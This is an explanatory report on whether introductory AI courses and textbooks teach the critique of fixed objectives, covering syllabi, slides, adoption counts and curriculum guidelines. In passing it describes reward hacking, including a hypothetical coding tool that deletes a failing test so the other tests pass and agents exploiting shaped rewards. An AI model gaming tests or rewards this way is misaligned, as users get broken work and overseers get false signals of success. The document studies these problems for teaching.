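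For Stanford CS221's Society homework, students choose an AI product, such as the coding tools Cursor or Claude Code, and use it for at least 20 minutes. They may not choose general assistants such as ChatGPT. In one question, students consider how the company deals with misalignment and whether the product might "reward hack", which the staff explain as optimizing for the wrong objective. Most of the homework covers other topics, including prices, misuse, bias, privacy, copyright and jobs.

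Real products make the problem less artificial but harder to diagnose. Suppose a coding tool deletes a failing test so that all the remaining tests pass. Students can see that a user wouldn't want this. But they can't tell whether training rewarded passing tests or the model misunderstood the request, because the company hasn't published the reward, whereas in Pac-Man they can read the score in the code. But students can correct the coding tool and see whether it changes its behavior, which they can't do in Pac-Man.

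The newest version of CS221 with a public schedule appears to be spring 2026, taught by Moses Charikar and Zachary Robertson, who had also taught the course a year earlier. Its schedule returns to the older order of topics and has neither the "AI & Society" lecture nor the Society homework. The last lecture includes the future of AI. Students could choose between a project and an "AI Product Deep Dive". The deep dive sounds similar to Liang's homework, but any alignment question in it would have reached only the students who chose it.

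The schedules for the two later versions of CS221 have no lecture devoted to alignment, but the autumn 2024 and spring 2025 schedules didn't either, and the spring 2025 course still had the graded questions. Both later versions kept a Pac-Man homework. Whether that homework still had the three questions is unverified, though Charikar and Robertson had used them in 2025 and had no obvious reason to drop them.

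## Courses elsewhere that use Berkeley's slides or the textbook

Instructors at many other universities teach introductory AI with the slides Dan Klein and Pieter Abbeel wrote for CS188, Russell and Norvig's textbook, or both. Their students might encounter the critique of fixed objectives in the assigned reading, in a lecture or in graded work, and a course can include it in any one of these without the others. The courses below are examples with public materials, not a representative sample, so they can show how courses come to include or omit the critique, but not how often they do.

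### What Texas took from Berkeley

The University of Texas at Austin has used Berkeley's slides in CS343, its introductory course, since at least 2017. In the honors version, *CS343H*, Stone (2017) credited Klein and Abbeel for the original slides and Scott Niekum, then at Texas, for changes to them. Stone and Zhu used a later version in *CS343* in spring 2021, and Zhu used another in spring 2023. All three opening lectures define "rational" as "maximally achieving pre-defined goals", as Abbeel did in 2012, and name the third edition as the textbook.

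Texas therefore inherited the older Berkeley slides, which don't contain the critique. In 2017 it had little alternative, because the full argument didn't reach CS188's first lecture until January 2021, the same month Stone and Zhu gave their first lecture. By 2023 a version with the critique existed, but Zhu's slides still credit Klein and Abbeel and link to ai.berkeley.edu, the public site for their materials. Russell and Song made their slides for one term's class. An instructor who starts from the Klein and Abbeel slides gets the definition of rationality without Russell's objection to it.

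The Texas instructors added questions of their own. In 2017 Stone asked who is liable if a robot driver has an accident and whether machines will surpass human intelligence. In 2021 and 2023 the slides also included the questions of whether students would rather have been born 50 years earlier or later, and whether AI is moving us in the right direction. The text of the slides doesn't include Russell's argument, though a lecturer could easily have given it as an answer. In 2021 Russell was telling Berkeley students that AI needed a new foundation, but the Texas slides from that year, like those from 2017, quote a remark he made in 1995, comparing the work of theorists to "bricks, beams, and mortar" from which others could build cathedrals.

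One line on the Texas slides comes close to the critique by describing rational behavior as "Entirely dependent on goals!" This naturally raises the question of who chose the goals and what they left out.

Written responses to readings, which counted for 5% of the grade in 2017 and 2021, gave students another chance to raise the problem with fixed objectives. The first reading was a report on AI's likely effects on society. The reactions that Stone and Zhu showed the class in 2021 were about self-driving cars, bias, policy and an oath for software engineers. One student contrasted the warnings of Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking with the report's assurance that there was "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon". None of the reactions was about objectives. Stone and Zhu listed ethics as a topic near the end of the course. Zhu's 2023 list has "AI research trends" in that part of the course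 and no ethics, and written responses no longer count toward the grade.

### Two alignment researchers who kept the old definition

Stone and Zhu mainly study robots. If instructors' research affects what they teach beginners, the effect should be easier to see in courses taught by people who work on alignment.

Daniel Brown of the University of Utah studies how machines can learn what people want. In his opening lecture for fall 2025, *CS 4300/6300*, he tells students about his research on models of human preferences and on AI safety. He then uses Klein and Abbeel's definition of rationality and their slogan, "Maximize Your Expected Utility". He added a slide beside the definition that gives a second possible title for the course, ending in "Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty!" The lecture's text doesn't raise the possibility that an agent is uncertain about its goals.

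Brown's schedule, *CS 4300/6300 Artificial Intelligence*, places related ideas in the last three of 26 teaching classes, not counting the midterm and two review sessions. These covered ethics, then imitation learning and inverse reinforcement learning, then human feedback and language models. A short reading assignment, numbered as homework 7, was due the day before the ethics class. The timing suggests that the reading was about ethics, but its subject is unverified.

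Brown taught a graduate version in spring 2024, and his slides cover the case where the objective is unknown. *Inverse RL and Reward Learning from Preferences* starts with a Markov decision process that has no reward function, plus a set of demonstrations by someone acting optimally. The class has to work out the rewards on a small map, and Brown shows several answers that fit the demonstrations. The rewards could be +1 for one kind of square, −1 for another and 0 for the rest, or ten times those values. They could also be 0 everywhere, since every way of acting is then equally good.

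He concludes that infinitely many reward functions explain the same behavior. As examples, he lists multiplying every reward by a positive number and adding the same constant to each. The second works only if the agent can't affect how long the task lasts. In the textbook's grid world, adding 1 to every reward would change the living reward from −0.04 to 0.96, and the agent would avoid both exits forever.

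Later in the lecture, Brown presents T-REX, a method he helped develop that learns a reward function from ranked demonstrations. In an Atari driving game, the best of 12 demonstrations scored 84, and the program trained on the learned reward scored 520. Under the heading "Reward Hacking", he then criticizes T-REX for finding a single reward function that fits the rankings well without considering alternatives, since that function may have picked up an accidental pattern. On the next slide, he instead assigns a probability to each possible reward function.

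Suppose a person steers a robot around a warehouse and always avoids an area with a red floor and shelves of glassware. The person might be assigning a penalty of 10 to crossing red floors or a penalty of 10 to passing close to glass, and both explanations fit equally well. A program that keeps only one explanation might pick the red floor. In a second warehouse, where the glass is on a gray floor, it would then assign no penalty to driving past the shelves. A program that gives each explanation a probability of 50% would calculate an expected penalty of 5 for driving past them, so it would take any detour with a penalty below 5.

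This is Russell's second principle in a form that students can program. If Brown used the same material in fall 2025, the class reached it on November 25, 14 weeks after the lecture on pre-defined goals. In the next lecture of the 2024 version, *Large Language Models and RL from Human Feedback*, Brown asked what to do when a person can't demonstrate a task. People can often compare two attempts at something they couldn't do themselves.

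Scott Niekum, who had revised the slides at Texas, now teaches at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and lists AI safety and alignment among his interests in *CS383* (Niekum, 2025). He rewrote much of the opening lecture to explain why search, planning and probability still matter when most students have heard mainly of deep learning. His examples include developers using reinforcement learning to make language models "aligned" (his quotation marks). But he kept the definition of rationality as achieving pre-defined goals.

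Ethics moved from the second lecture of Niekum's course in spring 2023 (Niekum, *Ethical Frameworks and Decision Making*) to the last class in fall 2025, "AI Ethics and Loose Ends", on December 9 (*CS 383*, 2025). The last homework was due that day, and Niekum had told students that the exams would be very similar to the homework. Even if he discussed fixed objectives in that class, the final exam probably didn't cover them.

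Both men teach the critique more directly to graduate students. University of Utah's *CS 6960 Human-AI Alignment* has classes on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, problems in specifying rewards, and existential risk. The catalog description of UMass Amherst's *Computer Science 690S* (2026), Niekum's alignment course, contrasts alignment research with the standard machine learning paradigm, which "assumes that learning objectives are directly provided". He could have made the same point in his introductory slides, where the word "pre-defined" appears.

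Instructors do edit the slides. Berkeley's first lecture has a quiz on whether AI can drive along Telegraph Avenue and shop at Berkeley Bowl. Stone changed these to 6th Street on a Friday night and the Texas supermarket chain HEB, and Brown changed the supermarket to Walmart. Ren (2024), in *CS181*, the introductory course at ShanghaiTech University in China, asks about the streets of Shanghai and the convenience store FamilyMart. All of them kept the phrase "maximally achieving pre-defined goals". The local examples are easy to replace, but most of the methods taught in the following weeks require goals that someone has already defined.

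### Reward hacking in a lecture on utilities

Lotzi Bölöni's course at the University of Central Florida, *CAP 5636*, shows that the critique can fit into an ordinary technical lecture. He scheduled the lecture for September 30, between games and Markov decision processes (Bölöni, 2025). The course is for graduate students and requires either an earlier AI course or his permission, but most of its topics are the same as Berkeley's.

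UCF's slides, *Utilities and rationality*, cover much of the same material as Russell and Song's lecture on rational decisions, including lotteries, circular preferences and the conditions for a utility function. Their text includes no credit to Berkeley. Bölöni also compares two ways of building an intelligent agent. A designer can specify what the agent should do in every situation, or specify a utility function and let the agent work out what to do.

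The first approach soon runs into exceptions. Bölöni's example is an instruction to buy milk, unless you already have some, or it is 2 a.m., or there is a hurricane or a zombie attack. The second approach raises the questions of where the utility function comes from and whether such a function can express every rational behavior. The theorem about expected utility answers only the second question. Bölöni returns to the first question in the last four of about 20 slides.

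He begins by asking, "Who decides on the rewards?" Some rewards are natural, such as money the agent earns. Others are artificial, because designers add them to make learning easier. In a maze, for example, the agent might get a reward every time it moves closer to the exit, not just when it gets there.

An agent rewarded for each step toward an exit can earn more by moving back and forth than by going straight there. Suppose the exit is four steps away and worth 5, each step closer earns 1, each step away earns 0, and the agent has 20 steps. Going straight to the exit earns 4 + 5 = 9. If the agent first spends 16 steps moving away and back, it earns 8 more, for a total of 17. The designer can fix this by subtracting 1 for each step away. Steps away and back then cancel out, so what the agent earns on the way depends only on where it starts and ends.

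Bölöni's next slide is about reward hacking. He mentions the racing boat that circles its targets without finishing, and a robot that is supposed to learn to stack blocks. If the reward counts "blocks not touching the table", the robot might learn to knock them onto the floor. He adds that an agent is more likely to hack a more complex reward function, which is doubtful as a general rule. The block reward is very simple, and a designer would fix it by adding a condition, such as requiring each block to rest on another. Complexity is more clearly to blame in the maze, where an extra reward caused the trouble.

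On the third slide, Bölöni asks how to specify the utilities of a self-driving car, and suggests traffic rules, travel time, energy and safety. The last slide is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad, human-like abilities. He describes the alignment problem as getting an AGI to share preferences with "humanity / smart humans / important humans / me!" He asks whether anyone can specify human utility, who gets to do it, and whether we would be happy with the result, given how much people seek pleasure. He also asks whether it would be better to limit what the machine may do, as in Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics.

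These four slides cover most of the problem Russell describes. Bölöni asks how to find the right utility function or how to restrain a machine that has the wrong one. He doesn't include Russell's solution, in which the machine remains uncertain about the utility function and learns from people.

The lecture fell within the material for the second midterm, on October 21, which covered games through Markov decision processes. The exam could therefore have included a question on reward hacking, though whether it did is unverified. Bölöni returned to related subjects in later classes on human feedback and inverse reinforcement learning, and on November 20 he listed "Alignment problems" as part of a class on AGI.

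### Which edition, and which chapter

Instructors who don't lecture on the critique can still assign the first chapter of the textbook's fourth edition, which covers it in Sections 1.1.5 and 1.5.

The introductory course at the University of California, Davis, ECS170, used the textbook in fall 2025. Its *Tentative Course Schedule* (2025) lists all of chapter 1 for the first class and again a week later, for a lecture called "AI Traditions". The schedule doesn't name the edition, but it places decision trees in chapter 19, as the fourth edition does. Students also submitted ten reading reflections, and the first was due two days after "AI Traditions", so they may have received credit for writing about fixed objectives. The six quizzes didn't cover chapter 1. The first was only about search, and the topic guide for the rest lists games, machine learning and reinforcement learning.

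Harvard's CS182 used the same edition in fall 2022, but its readings began after the critique in chapter 1. In *CS 182 Lecture 1*, Procaccia and Gil assigned chapter 2 for the first lecture and chapter 3 for the next. Chapter 2 does contain a milder warning, the example of the badly scored vacuum cleaner. The first lecture uses a taxi as an example and gives its performance measure as "Safe, fast, legal, maximize profits", without specifying how to trade safety against profit.

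The lecturers still planned to cover the subject, and listed value alignment as an ethics topic along with fairness and Embedded EthiCS, Harvard's program for teaching ethics within computer science courses. The date and length of that teaching are unverified. Harvard's lecturers may well have discussed the critique in class without assigning it. Davis did assign it, though possibly with no lecture on it.

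The edition students use can matter as much as the chapter they are assigned. At Utah, Brown assigned Section 1.1 and chapter 2 for the first class, and told students in *Course Syllabus* to read the assigned sections beforehand. His slides name the third edition, where Section 1.1 has no passage on beneficial machines. But his schedule gives fourth-edition numbers for some later readings, so some students probably had the newer book. Only those students would have read the argument, in Section 1.1.5, as part of the assignment.

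Niekum also assigned Section 1.1, but he told students to "be sure to get the 3rd edition" because other editions wouldn't match the readings or contain everything they needed. He had a practical reason, since publishers renumber chapters and instructors build years of assignments around the old numbers. As a result, a 2025 class taught by an alignment researcher used a textbook that lacks the field's best-known statement of the alignment problem.

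Another schedule, for *CS 4700* in spring 2025, assigns Sections 1.1 to 1.5, but its reading list doesn't name an edition. Section 1.5 is "Risks and Benefits of AI" in the fourth edition and the chapter summary in the third.

Assigning the fourth edition doesn't guarantee that the lectures reflect it. Ren's main textbook at ShanghaiTech was the fourth edition, which has been available in Chinese since 2022. The timeline in his first lecture runs to 2023, so he or his sources had updated the slides well after Russell and Song's course. The slides still define rationality in terms of pre-defined goals, and their text doesn't mention the textbook's objection to this.

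An instructor who follows the book closely has several chances to teach the critique. AINS5001, an eight-week course in summer 2026, used slides for most of the fourth edition's chapters. According to its *Syllabus* (2026), the class began with chapter 1, spent week 6 on chapters 16 to 18 and finished with chapter 27, on ethics and safety. Week 6 could have included the off-switch game and assistance games. But the course had 24 meetings for 24 chapters, so a lecturer who ran short of time could easily have dropped both.

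### Students who present Russell's paper

At the Rose-Hulman Institute of Technology in Indiana, students had to explain the critique themselves. The 2024 syllabus for *CSSE 413* doesn't name a textbook, but it lists projects, essays on key papers and two presentations. For one presentation, small teams covered an assigned article on the impact of AI, and the presentation and report were worth 10% of the grade.

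One of the six assigned topics was Russell's paper "Provably Beneficial AI". Rose-Hulman's schedule lists one team in each of the two class sections presenting it on May 9, with nine of the 48 listed students between them. The other 39 presented other topics, such as E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" or the companion chatbot Replika, though they could have heard their classmates explain Russell's paper.

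The slides by Zhang, Lee and colleagues in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* describe value alignment, the off switch, four common replies to concerns about AI, and Russell's three principles. They also explain why ordinary inverse reinforcement learning isn't enough and present the cooperative version as the remedy.

The students also simplified some of Russell's results. They wrote that the cooperative version "solves" the value alignment problem and the off-switch problem, though the off-switch result holds only under certain conditions. But on the same slide they noted that the robot is provably beneficial in "some cases". In their evaluation, they judged the risks realistic and expected differences between people's preferences to make training slow and expensive. They thought misuse was no different from misuse of other technology.

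This is the clearest evidence from any of these courses that students worked on the critique for a grade. Unlike a syllabus or a lecturer's slides, it is also evidence of what they understood. But it comes from one team, and the instructor's comments on it are unverified.

By fall 2026 the course was Rose-Hulman's *CSSE 313* (2026), and its grading included quizzes and participation but no longer included the presentation on the impact of AI. Students still write essays and, according to the course description, "study the building of beneficial AI systems", so Russell's paper could be among the readings. Slides from Rose-Hulman (2024) show that students in a separate course on the impact of AI presented the same paper in November 2024, and Rose-Hulman's *Artificial Intelligence Degrees* now lists a course called AI Safety. Students who take only the general course may miss a topic that the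 institute teaches more fully in other courses.

### Courses in Europe

At the University of Edinburgh, second-year students can take Informatics 2D, which covers logic, planning and reasoning with uncertainty. In 2023 the course ended with Alex Lascarides's lecture *AI and Ethics*. Unlike most ethics lectures in these courses, it criticizes the form of the objective itself. Lascarides writes that traditional reward functions are a problem because they turn a state of the world into a single number. That number doesn't show how basic human values relate to one another, such as whether safety matters more than comfort and what margins are acceptable for each.

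Suppose a self-driving car's reward is its comfort score minus its risk score. A smooth driving style has a comfort of 8 and a risk of 4, for a reward of 4. A jerkier style, in which the car brakes whenever it is unsure, has a comfort of 5 and no risk, for a reward of 5, so the car drives that way. Passengers complain, and an engineer multiplies comfort by 1.5. The reward is now 12 − 4 = 8 for the smooth style and 7.5 for the jerky one, so the car switches to the smooth style and takes more risks, although nobody changed the penalty for risk.

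Lascarides gives a real example of this, the 2018 death of a pedestrian struck by an Uber test car in Arizona. She tells students that developers had changed the reward function because rides were too bumpy, and that the death was a direct result. This account is too simple, because the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the probable cause was the safety driver looking at a phone instead of watching the road. Uber had also turned off emergency braking while the computer was driving, to avoid erratic behavior, which supports part of her point.

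She ends by calling for much more research on aligning preference models with human values, but doesn't propose that machines should be uncertain about those values. Only about two of the 14 slides deal with reward functions. Whether the exam covered them is unverified, as is the 2023 reading list. The course continues, according to the catalog entry for the University of Edinburgh's *Informatics 2D* (2026).

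The University of Liège in Belgium offers a course based on the textbook's third edition, graded 60% on a written exam and 40% on programming projects, according to its *INFO8006 1*. Gilles Louppe's outline ends with a lecture called "Artificial General Intelligence and beyond". The critique of fixed objectives would fit naturally there, but how the lecture treats objectives is unverified.

*General remarks* (2026), the page for a summer 2026 course at Neu-Ulm in Germany, recommends the global version of the fourth edition but notes that the library has the third. Students who borrow the library's copy will miss the argument in chapter 1 of the fourth edition. The 90-minute exam covers everything discussed in the lectures, so if the lecturer raised the problem with fixed objectives, students would have had to prepare for it.

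### Reading, lectures and grades

In the table, "the critique" means all or a substantial part of the argument that a machine shouldn't treat a written objective as complete. A course can cover ethics without covering the critique.

| Course | Materials | Assigned as reading | Lectured on | Assessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas CS343 (2017, 2021, 2023) | Berkeley's slides, third edition | Not in that edition's chapter 1 | Not in the first lecture's slides | Unverified |
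| Utah CS4300 (fall 2025) | Berkeley's slides, mainly third edition | Section 1.1.5, only for students with the fourth edition | Related methods in the last two weeks of teaching | Homework on an ethics reading, subject unverified |
| UMass Amherst CS383 (fall 2025) | Berkeley's slides, third edition | Not in that edition's chapter 1 | Not in the first lecture's slides; last class unverified | Unlikely |
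| Central Florida CAP5636 (fall 2025, graduate) | Own slides, fourth edition recommended | No chapters listed | Yes, four slides on September 30 and part of a class on November 20 | Within the range of a midterm; questions unverified |
| Harvard CS182 (fall 2022) | Fourth edition | First reading skips chapter 1 | Value alignment listed; date and length unverified | Unverified |
| UC Davis ECS170 (fall 2025) | Fourth edition | Yes, all of chapter 1 | Unverified | Possibly in a reading reflection; not a quiz topic |
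| ShanghaiTech CS181 (fall 2024) | Berkeley's slides, fourth edition | Unverified | Not in the first lecture's slides | Unverified |
| Rose-Hulman CSSE413 (spring 2024) | Russell's paper | Yes, for two teams | Yes, by students on May 9 | Yes, 10% of the grade for nine students |
| Edinburgh Informatics 2D (2023) | Own slides, textbook unverified | Unverified | In part, about two slides in the final lecture | Unverified |
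| Liège INFO8006 (undated) | Third edition | Not in that edition's chapter 1 | Final lecture on AGI, content unverified | Unverified |
| Neu-Ulm (summer 2026) | Fourth edition recommended | Chapters unverified | Unverified | Exam covers all lectures |

The assessment column has the most gaps, partly because instructors publish slides and schedules more readily than exams. The entries for first lectures describe only the text that lecturers prepared, because slides don't record spoken answers to students' questions. The table also omits some courses that use these materials. For example, Jamshidi (2025) credits Klein and Abbeel for some of his slides in *CSCE 580* at the University of South Carolina, but his treatment of objectives is unverified.

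Topics taught late in a course may be left off the final exam. *Ethics and Trust in AI, continued* (2025), the December 8 lecture in the University of Wisconsin-Madison's CS540, covered AI safety and alignment, mainly through language models. In the same lecture, the instructors offered to publish a list of topics left off the final exam if more than half the class filled in course evaluations, and to leave off more if more than 70% did. Whether alignment was on the list is unverified.

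## How many universities teach the critique

Nobody seems to have counted the introductory courses that teach the case against fixed objectives. The nearest figure is the number of universities that use Russell and Norvig's textbook, usually given as about 1,500. People could easily mistake this for the number that teach the critique.

### Where the figure of 1,500 comes from

Stanford HAI's interview *Peter Norvig* (2021) puts the number of universities using the textbook at "some 1,500". Its publisher, Pearson, advertises "more than 1,500". Neither gives a source, but the book's website has a list that was titled "1549 Schools That Have Adopted AIMA" (the initials of the book's title) in December 2023. The figure therefore probably comes from that list, not from sales records or a survey.

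The total has risen. MIRI (2013) gave it as 1,200 in October 2013. The author note in *Human Compatible* (2019) gives over 1,300 universities in 118 countries, and by 2022 the total was more than 1,500 in 135 countries.

It is unverified how Russell and Norvig find out about adoptions, whether they record the edition, and whether they ever remove a school. The title suggests a running total, since a school that used the first edition only in 1996 still "has adopted" the book. The figures could be rising because schools are never removed from the list or because the book keeps gaining users.

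If Russell and Norvig have never removed a school from their list, at least 1,200 of the 1,549 schools (77%) joined it by 2013, when the third edition was the newest. Many of those schools have probably switched to the fourth edition since then, but the total doesn't show how many. Pearson uses the figure of 1,500 universities to describe the fourth edition, but the figure may include schools that use older editions. Stanford HAI gave the same number only 18 months after the fourth edition came out, and some courses were still using the third edition in 2025.

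### From an adoption to a lesson

For the textbook to bring the critique into a course, several things have to happen after the university adopts it:

1. The course has to use the fourth edition.
2. The instructor has to require the book, or students have to read it anyway.
3. The reading has to include Section 1.1.5 or Section 1.5. In the Global Edition of *Artificial Intelligence*, Section 1.5 starts on page 49 and the chapter summary starts on page 52, so an instructor in a hurry can easily leave it out.
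4. The instructor has to discuss the argument or set work on it, since students often skim an introduction.

Courses at Texas, Berkeley, Harvard and possibly UC Davis each missed a different one of these steps in at least one term.

The result depends heavily on the share of schools that pass each step. If 90% of the remaining schools pass each of the four steps, about 984 universities (1,500 × 0.9⁴) teach the critique from the book. If half pass each step, the number is about 94, and if 30% do, it is about 12. Nobody has measured any of these percentages, so the adoption figure is consistent with anywhere from about a dozen universities to almost a thousand.

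The number of universities that teach the critique could also be higher than the list's total, because a course can teach the critique without the book, as Stanford's has. The list counts universities, not courses or students, so a university that uses the book in one small graduate seminar adds as much to the total as one that assigns it to several hundred undergraduates.

### Counting syllabi

A collection of syllabi is a better source for counting courses. Open Syllabus gathers syllabi from universities, ranks the titles they contain, and counts a book once for each syllabus it appears on. But it counts suggested reading the same as required reading. Even a perfect count of the textbook would not show which chapters instructors assign.

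Researchers have also checked syllabi for ethics in general. *How AI Ethics is Taught*, a paper from a 2026 conference on computer science education, covers 955 syllabi for AI-related courses at top US universities. Of these courses, 83, or about 9%, included AI ethics. Slides by Fiesler, who studies technology ethics at the University of Colorado, give a similar figure from a 2019 paper she co-wrote. It found that 12% of technical classes in AI, machine learning and data science explicitly mentioned ethics, privacy or something similar in the course description or syllabus.

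Neither percentage measures how often the critique is taught. Both reviews depend on what instructors put in writing, and a syllabus might describe a whole lecture in three words. Ethics is also the wrong category to search for. At Central Florida, Bölöni's slides on reward hacking are in a lecture called "Utilities and rationality", which a search for ethics could easily miss. Abbeel's last lecture at Berkeley in 2021 would count as ethics, although most of it was about problems other than fixed objectives.

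The definitions in these reviews make this worse. *How AI Ethics is Taught* introduces the subject with bias, privacy, accountability and societal impact. *AI Ethics Education in India* (Mittal, Parthasarathy and Joshi, 2025) introduces its review of 3,395 computing syllabi with almost the same list. The only obvious place for a lecture on King Midas is under societal impact.

Degree requirements are easier to check than the content of lectures. Muzny and colleagues found that 37.9% of 66 AI majors in the US require a course on AI ethics, compared with 24.1% of 87 AI minors. About 92% of the majors and 78% of the minors require a general AI course. The ethics course gives students a second chance to learn the critique, but it may also lead instructors of the general course to leave the critique to the ethics course, so that students learn it separately from how to optimize objectives.

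Comparing course names reveals even less. In *Comparative Analysis Vision of Worldwide AI Courses* (2024), Xia, Li and Cheng compared offerings at 29 institutions with the ACM's 2023 guidelines and found that they matched well. Muzny and colleagues point out that the method consisted of counting words and grouping courses with similar names. A course called "Artificial Intelligence" therefore matches the guidelines regardless of what it teaches about fixed objectives.

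### Asking the instructors

A survey could ask instructors about the critique directly. *A Survey of Current Practice and Teaching of AI* (2016), by Wollowski, Selkowitz and colleagues including Norvig, came close to a suitable design. It asked AI instructors to list the main topics of their courses under 13 categories, along with topics they would like to add and their reasons for leaving them out. It came four years before the fourth edition, so it can't show the book's effect, but a new version with an added question about the critique would be useful. The reasons would matter because an instructor who lacks time needs a different kind of help from one who thinks the critique is wrong.

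The main difficulty is getting universities to respond. The AI Index (2021), Stanford's annual report on the field, sent a survey on AI ethics teaching to 73 universities, and only 18 replied. The questionnaire also didn't list "ethics modules embedded into CS courses" as an option, so respondents had to write it in under "Others". Stanford's own introductory course later used such a module to teach reward hacking.

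A low response rate can badly distort the result if instructors who care about a subject are more likely to answer questions about it. Suppose a researcher writes to 200 instructors, of whom 40, or 20%, teach the critique. If half of those 40 reply but only a fifth of the other 160 do, the researcher gets 20 + 32 = 52 replies, which is about the same response rate as the AI Index. Instructors who teach the critique would then make up 20 of the 52 replies, or 38%.

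If the researcher instead drew 200 courses at random and obtained the readings, slides and exams for each, the estimate would usually be within about six percentage points of the truth. That would take a few months, mostly spent writing to instructors to ask for unpublished exams.

Without a survey, Norvig's impression is some evidence of what courses teach. He said in the 2021 interview that students in AI courses are given simple, clearly stated problems, the data, and "a pre-defined objective", and come to see their job as maximizing it. In real projects, he added, professionals have to define the objectives themselves. He was generalizing from experience, but he had helped write the best-known warning on the subject a year and a half earlier, and he didn't suggest that it had changed how people teach. His advice is milder than Russell's, because people can learn to choose better objectives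 without giving up the standard model.

### What the curriculum guidelines ask for

Curriculum guidelines show what a committee of experts thought every student should learn, though not what instructors teach. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) joined ACM and IEEE-CS, which had written earlier versions, to produce *Computer Science Curricula 2023* (2024). Norvig, but not Russell, sat on the committee for the AI chapter.

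ACM's *Introduction to Knowledge Model* (2024) explains the three levels of topic. Every computer science graduate must know the "CS core". The "KA core", for "knowledge area", is for students who study a field in more depth, and everything else is optional. Value alignment has no entry of its own at any level, but an instructor could fit the critique under several topics:

| Topic in the AI chapter | Level | How an instructor could use it |
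|---|---|---|
| Underspecified or ill-posed problems | CS core | Ask what a stated goal leaves out |
| Unintended consequences, listed with bias | CS core | Show a reward that produces behavior nobody wanted |
| Human autonomy and oversight | CS core | Ask when a machine has a reason to let people stop it |
| Objective functions in machine learning | KA core | Ask who chose the function, and why |
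| Preferences and utility functions | Optional | Teach the off-switch game |
| Learning from demonstration and inverse reinforcement learning | Optional | Infer a reward from someone's choices |

The topics closest to Russell's remedy are optional, and the core topics are broad enough that an instructor could cover them all without mentioning fixed objectives.

ACM also published logs of the main comments on three drafts, with the committee's replies. According to ACM's *Version Alpha Revision Report* (2023), the committee added inverse reinforcement learning to the guidelines because a reviewer asked for it. Another reviewer wanted the introductory unit to cover collaboration between AI systems and people or other systems, but the committee left that for other units. ACM's *Version Beta Revision Report* (2023) records that a reviewer of the next draft proposed fewer units on search and more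 on ethical AI. The committee replied that it needed the hours for search and that ethics was already included.

The committee consulted most widely in October 2023, when it invited comments from the members of AAAI and of its education community. Ten of the 14 comments in ACM's *Gamma Version Revision Report* (2023) ask for more on ethics or privacy, and none mentions alignment or a wrong objective. The committee raised the time for applications and societal impact from two hours to three in each core, but the extra hour also had to cover generative models.

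One exchange in that log bears on the central point of Russell's argument. Under the guidelines, students should be able to list the characteristics of a problem, such as whether chance plays a part. A reviewer wanted to add ethical issues to the list. The committee refused, arguing that ethics belongs with the application because the same abstract problem could have very different ethical implications in a video game and in real life.

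Russell and Norvig's first chapter implies that moving a task from a game to the real world changes the problem itself. In spring 2021, Russell and Song's class listed a known performance measure among the characteristics a problem can have. The guidelines could do the same in one line, without adding hours, and every student would then at least learn that an objective can be unknown.

ACM could still add the critique in the next edition, for which it invites suggestions on its website. The only suggestion accepted so far for the introductory unit is the role of generative AI in society, according to ACM's *AI-Introduction*.

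But the effect on courses might be small. *Artificial Intelligence in the CS2023 Undergraduate Computer Science Curriculum* describes worldwide use of the guidelines, but Muzny and colleagues found no documentation of any university applying them to its whole curriculum. Instructors who consult the guidelines can also choose which parts to use.

More recent recommendations have much the same gap. For the Computing Research Association's *Designing AI Curriculum Pathways* (2026), 29 participants from 29 institutions met to agree on what an AI program should contain. Their eight foundational areas include reinforcement learning, generative AI and AI agents. Under ethics they listed human-computer interaction, fairness, accountability and transparency. They didn't name alignment or safety, even among the supplementary areas, where security and privacy have a heading. The document is four pages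 of mostly headings, so the participants may have thought that "ethics" covered both.

### Whether the lessons change students

No published study seems to have measured whether teaching the critique changes what students know, how they design systems or which courses they take next. The nearest evidence is about ethics teaching in general. *Embedded EthiCS* (2018) includes student evaluations of the guest lectures in Harvard's pilot program, in which between 80% and 100% of respondents in each course agreed that the ethics lecture was interesting. These ratings don't show whether the lectures changed how students design systems, and the survey had no comparison group.

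A large course could supply better evidence in one term. In a course with 300 students, for example, the homework system could randomly give half of them an extra question about a faulty objective, such as a route planner's objective that omits a relevant factor, and give the other half a technical question of the same length. All the students would take a short test beforehand so that the researchers could check that the two groups started out alike.

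The final test could describe a hospital robot that scores well while nurses complain about it, and ask what the student would check first. It shouldn't ask whether fixed objectives are dangerous, because students would recognize the expected answer. Graders would record whether the student questions the score or looks only for a bug, without knowing which homework the student had. A second case should contain a real bug and a good objective, so that students can't do well by blaming the objective every time.

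The researchers should also record whether students suggest a way for people to correct the robot while it is running. A student who proposes a better score has learned that objectives can be wrong, but may not know why Russell wants the machine to be uncertain about its objective.

With 150 students in each group, the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting an effect if 30% of the comparison group and 46% of the other group questioned the score. One homework question probably has a smaller effect. Detecting a rise from 30% to 35% with the same reliability would take about 1,400 students in each group, so several universities would have to run the same experiment. Students also discuss homework with friends, which would make the two groups more alike and the measured effect too small.

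The same students could take another test a year later, and enrollment records would show whether more of those who had the extra question later took a course on AI safety. Berkeley could also use old exams and enrollment records to compare terms when Russell taught CS188 with terms when he didn't. That would be cheaper, but students who chose his course may already have been interested in the subject, and the instructors differed in much more than their opening lectures.
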